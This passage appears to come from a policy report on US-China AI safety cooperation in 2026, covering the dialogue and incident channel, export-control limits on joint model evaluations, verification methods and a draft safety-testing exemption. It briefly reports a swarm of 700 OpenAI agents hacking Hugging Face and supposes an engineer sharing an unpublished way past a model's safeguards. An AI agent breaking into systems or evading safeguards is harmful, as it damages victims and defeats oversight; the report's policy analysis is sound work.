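Singapore has shown that a third country can bring the two sides together. In April 2025 it hosted a conference on AI safety research that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The *Singapore Consensus*, which they helped produce, lists research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling AI after release. The participants did not need to share a model or a server to write it, so it is better evidence that Singapore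 can host discussions than that it can host joint experiments.

A neutral lab could also run the same tests on American and Chinese models and publish scores that both governments would have some reason to trust, which neither country's institute can do credibly alone. China says it wants such contacts to continue. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of interfering in scientific and technological cooperation between China and other countries, according to Xinhua.

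The opposing view is that a lab running on American chips can stay neutral only as long as the US government allows it. The lab can't easily switch to Chinese chips, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere could breach US export law. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the licence list, so moving from Singapore to Vietnam might not help for long.

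This argument is strongest for developers like G42, which need tens of thousands of chips. A testing lab needs far fewer. With 160 chips, it can serve a Chinese partner for years without coming near the limit, provided its data centre has few other Chinese customers. The lab's contract with an American developer is a greater weakness, because the developer can end it without any change in the law if it does not want a tester who also works with a Chinese competitor. A lab that tested only open-weight models would avoid that pressure, but it would have no early access to the most capable American systems.

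## The 2026 US-China AI dialogue and proposals for a safety exemption

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step changed an export control or a blocking rule. An exemption for safety work would require further legal action in each country, and neither government is known to have drafted such an exemption.

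### The talks from May to September

The two governments had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and focused on managing risk, while China saw the talks more as part of stabilizing the overall relationship.

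President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI again. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May without giving an agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American media reports, summarised by The Wire China, named three topics for the summit: AI systems that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. The summit also created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", which the Council on Foreign Relations says leaves AI and export controls "outside the room". A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, regretted that China had not set out clear aims, because this let the United States choose many of the topics.

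The United States and China held the first session of the dialogue in September, as part of their regular trade talks (China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

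The timing was poor because, twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thought an alert system could work anyway because the two sides need only accept that they share vulnerabilities. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

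Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the channel at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results. The American wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), differs slightly from the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

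| Matter | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

The difference in names probably has no practical effect, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. More seriously, neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

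The White House has also set limits on the talks. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Bessent's promise and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, also reports that he said the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. This was the closest either government had come to proposing work on evaluations, though exchanging practices is much less than testing a model together.

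Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the November 2026 rule on remote access took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reported Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but mentioned no military agreement. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

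Xiong also did not mention the exchange of testing practices or the session due that month. The Korea Times had taken "by November" to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself. If that is correct, a short conversation between the leaders may have been the second exchange. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these texts creates an exemption for safety work. The September list comes closest to affecting the controls, because it endorses extending the results of the 2025 trade talks in Kuala Lumpur. Those results included suspending the American affiliates rule and China's claim of control over foreign products containing its rare earths. The extension keeps both rules suspended temporarily, for safety institutes and manufacturers alike.

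### What officials and companies may already share

An exchange of testing practices needs little new legal authority if it is limited to methods. Officials from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, may give their Chinese counterparts anything the government has published and explain how they choose tests, repeat them and grade the answers. The EAR also contain a licence exception, GOV, for items that a US agency sends abroad for its own official use or for a lawful US programme with a foreign government. It is unclear whether the new dialogue counts as such a programme.

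The exception does not override other laws. Officials may not share classified findings, and a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. CAISI's most useful knowledge comes from testing unreleased American models, and much of that knowledge belongs to the developers.

Companies have less freedom than officials. Suppose an engineer from an American developer describes an unpublished way to get past a model's safeguards at a workshop the two governments hold in Singapore. She can probably do so in front of a university scientist from Shanghai without a licence, but she needs one if an engineer from Zhipu is present, because Zhipu is on the Entity List. If her slides show the model's unpublished instructions for making a controlled toxin, she needs a licence for the university scientist too. A Chinese company presenting its own secret methods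 would have to check China's technology catalogue, although the October draft would give some joint research an automatic licence.

The incident channel has a similar problem. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If agents like these broke into a Chinese company's servers, the US government could alert Beijing, and the developer could send the victim technical details under the exemption for cyber incident response. But if the victim were on the Entity List, the developer would still need a separate licence. China's rules on software flaws would also stop a Chinese victim from telling the American AI developer about an unpublished flaw in another company's software.

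Governments can avoid most of these limits by passing on the warning themselves, but they first have to get the details from a company. Lim and Kok call the lack of private-sector involvement a weakness of the plan.

The negotiating officials also do not control every rule they might want to change. Bessent leads the American side, and his department helped write the November rule, but only Commerce can amend the EAR. Bessent has spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry runs the trade talks, but the Ministry of Justice applies Decree 835.

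### What Washington could do alone

The easiest proposal is for BIS to issue the guidance Bloomfield and colleagues want, confirming that good-faith testing does not breach the ban on helping weapons programmes. This would protect Americans who run such tests, whoever their colleagues are, but would not let them show a controlled answer to anyone new. A company might abuse the guidance by calling its weapons-related research an evaluation, so BIS would have to say what a genuine test involves, such as a written plan and a report to the developer. BIS could also easily withdraw the guidance, as it did with its advice on standards work with Huawei after ten months.

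A licence exception would be firmer, because it is written into the regulations and anyone who meets its conditions can use it without applying. BIS could write one for bona fide evaluations without waiting for Congress. It could cover a developer, outside testers and the controlled questions and answers they exchange. The State Department would have to make a matching change for military biological agents.

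Most of those who have asked for such relief want to work with allies or with their own foreign staff, so BIS could satisfy nearly all of them with an exception that leaves out China. Its exception for cybersecurity tools has a similar limit, since companies generally still need a licence to share controlled tools with someone acting for the Chinese government. A Chinese state institute would therefore gain nothing from an evaluation exception unless BIS expressly included it, and a listed institute would need a further provision.

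In 2025 OpenAI requested general authorisations for vetted staff. BIS and the State Department could issue these to named companies or to a whole class of projects. The authorisations could exclude a small evaluator that hires specialists for a month at a time. The main risk of abuse is in the vetting, because anyone approved carelessly would have access to every test. Officials could also favour companies they like. Publishing the criteria and the names of the approved companies would make both problems easier to see.

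An exemption for safety testing in the November rule would be easy to exploit unless BIS set a limit. A thousand H100s running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of what DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model on chips of the same raw speed. A cap of 50,000 chip-hours per project would be less than 2 per cent of DeepSeek's total, but would let a team run 800 chips for two and a half days, enough for a burst of tests with AI agents. BIS would have to count projects by their ultimate parent company, or one developer could get a separate allowance for each of 50 testing teams.

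### A promise from both governments

An American exemption would not change Chinese law, so the two governments could agree on a list of safety work and promise not to penalise anyone for doing it. The United States would promise not to impose Entity Listings, issue private letters or prosecute anyone over listed work. China would promise not to issue prohibition orders over that work, place anyone on the Malicious Entity List for it, or punish participants for complying with the American conditions.

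Article 4 of Decree 835 leaves room for such an agreement, and officials could make the promise in an exchange of letters. The promise would cover whatever institutes and projects the two sides named, including a lab in Singapore if both agreed.

Private lawsuits are harder to prevent, because a Chinese company can sue without a ministry's permission. If a tester withheld a controlled answer because the American conditions forbade sharing it, a Chinese partner might sue for damages. The promise would protect testers better if the Supreme People's Court told lower courts that complying with the agreed conditions is not a discriminatory measure.

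An American president could withdraw the promise as easily as Trump let the lawsuits over Cuba go ahead in 2019. Congress could also cut off funding. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from most bilateral work with China unless the FBI certifies that it poses no security risk.

Either government could abuse the list by proposing a company's product development as safety work, or by using it to watch or pressure the scientists it names. Listing only institutions and types of test, while the developer holds the individual names, would reduce the risk to scientists but make vetting harder.

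### How each side could check

A government is more likely to keep an exemption if it can check whether others are using it honestly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn their AI safety goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars. One author, Saad Siddiqui, also worked on the 2025 study that judged verification one of the easier areas for cooperation between rivals.

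They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat them as complementary. A joint evaluation shows why one method might not be enough. Suppose a Chinese institute says it used 20,000 chip-hours in Osaka, all to test one open model. As oversight, inspectors could interview the team and read its records, but they might miss a second set of records. A mathematical proof might show that a particular model produced the reported scores, without revealing the model, but it would not show what else the team ran. Equipment in the data centre could measure how long the chips ran, but those measurements alone could not distinguish testing from training.

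A different group would have to adopt each of these methods. Governments could make inspection a condition of an exemption, developers would have to cooperate in producing proofs, and data-centre operators would have to install the meters. Each could also be abused. An inspector could collect business secrets, a dishonest developer could supply proofs for a weaker model than the one it sells, and whoever builds a meter could hide a way to spy through it. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

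They are cautious about how soon this could work, saying that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry. An exemption written in early 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspection and ordinary records.

### The case against an exemption

The most serious objection is that an exemption would leak capability, because testers would learn methods and their institute could save the model's answers to train another model. American accusations of distillation make this a practical concern.

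The developer can limit that loss by capping the number of prompts, logging every one and closing the account when the test ends. About 6,000 prompts were enough for the allied institutes' second joint exercise. A Chinese company that wanted to distil a model would also be taking a needless risk by working through a named institute under a signed agreement when it could use thousands of anonymous accounts. These arguments are weaker for methods, because a tester can remember them.

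Espionage is also a concern, particularly because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. American officials should assume that anything a Shanghai tester sees can reach the Chinese government, and Chinese officials have reason to assume the same about CAISI and the Commerce Department. Vetting testers would not remove this risk, because even an honest tester may be compelled to share information. It would be better to exclude from the tests anything that either government could not accept the other knowing. This is a real concession to critics, because tests that use real pathogen instructions or working attack code would mostly stay within one country and its allies. The rule would limit tests for loss of control much less.

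The last objection is that an exemption would give up bargaining power. The audit dispute suggests that Beijing gives access when refusing has consequences, so Washington might regret granting an exemption without getting something in return. But permission to test models together is probably worth far less to Beijing than chips, so withholding it would give Washington little leverage. Even the chips may be worth less than they were. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 while they tried to build their own chips, though he has an interest in making the American position look strong. Washington could also make the exemption reciprocal, so that American testers gained access to a Chinese developer's unreleased model.

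If safety work is used as a bargaining chip, it could be halted over an unrelated dispute. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same to an AI dialogue. An exemption in each country's law would stay in force if talks were cancelled. It would also fit Kratsios's limits better than a joint body would, since each government would keep control of its own rules.

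### The minimum text of an exemption

The terms below would cover the lowest-risk joint tests. The time limits and computing cap are starting points for negotiation.

| Term, in plain words | Precedent |
|---|---|
| The exemption covers testing an AI model for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control dangers, and fixing the weaknesses found. | Yes: the 2017 exemption for disclosing software flaws |
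| The model's developer and institutes named by both governments may take part, including government institutes. Their vetted staff may be of any nationality. | Partly: US authorisations can name people, and the 2024 standards rule covers government bodies |
| A developer on the Entity List may receive the results of tests on its own model. | Only for low-level technology, under the standards rule |
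| Participants may share prompts, ordinary answers, scores and test software. They may not share weights, training methods or chip designs. | Partly: the standards rule also limits the kind of technology |
| Named testers may read sensitive cyber answers on the developer's premises but not copy them. For dangerous pathogens, testers from the other country see only scores. | Yes for reading without copying: the 2022 audit protocol |
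| Each project may use 50,000 chip-hours that do not count towards the November rule's limit. | None for safety work, though BIS exempts recommender systems |
| Participants notify both governments 30 days ahead and may start unless one objects in writing. | Partly: a 2023 BIS exception for some AI chips required 25 days' notice |
| Neither government will punish participants for work within these terms, or for refusing to go beyond them. | Partly: the 1998 American waivers for investors in Iran |
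| If a test finds a dangerous capability, the developer has 60 days to fix it before either government uses the finding to restrict foreign access, except in an emergency. | None |
| If a government withdraws the exemption or lists a participant, work already under way may finish within 90 days. | Partly: BIS temporarily allowed some dealings with Huawei in 2019 |

The text should also state that it does not restrict anything already lawful, to avoid the kind of doubt that the 2020 standards exemption created. Otherwise, lawyers might start asking for a notice before two scientists publish a paper together.

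The 60-day term would be the hardest to negotiate. The government that learns of a dangerous capability has a strong reason to act at once, as Lutnick did with Anthropic's models in June, and it would also decide what counts as an emergency. It could help to define an emergency, for instance by requiring evidence that someone outside the test is already using the weakness.

The computing allowance is the easiest term to start with, because it needs no agreement with China and BIS is still taking comments on the November rule.
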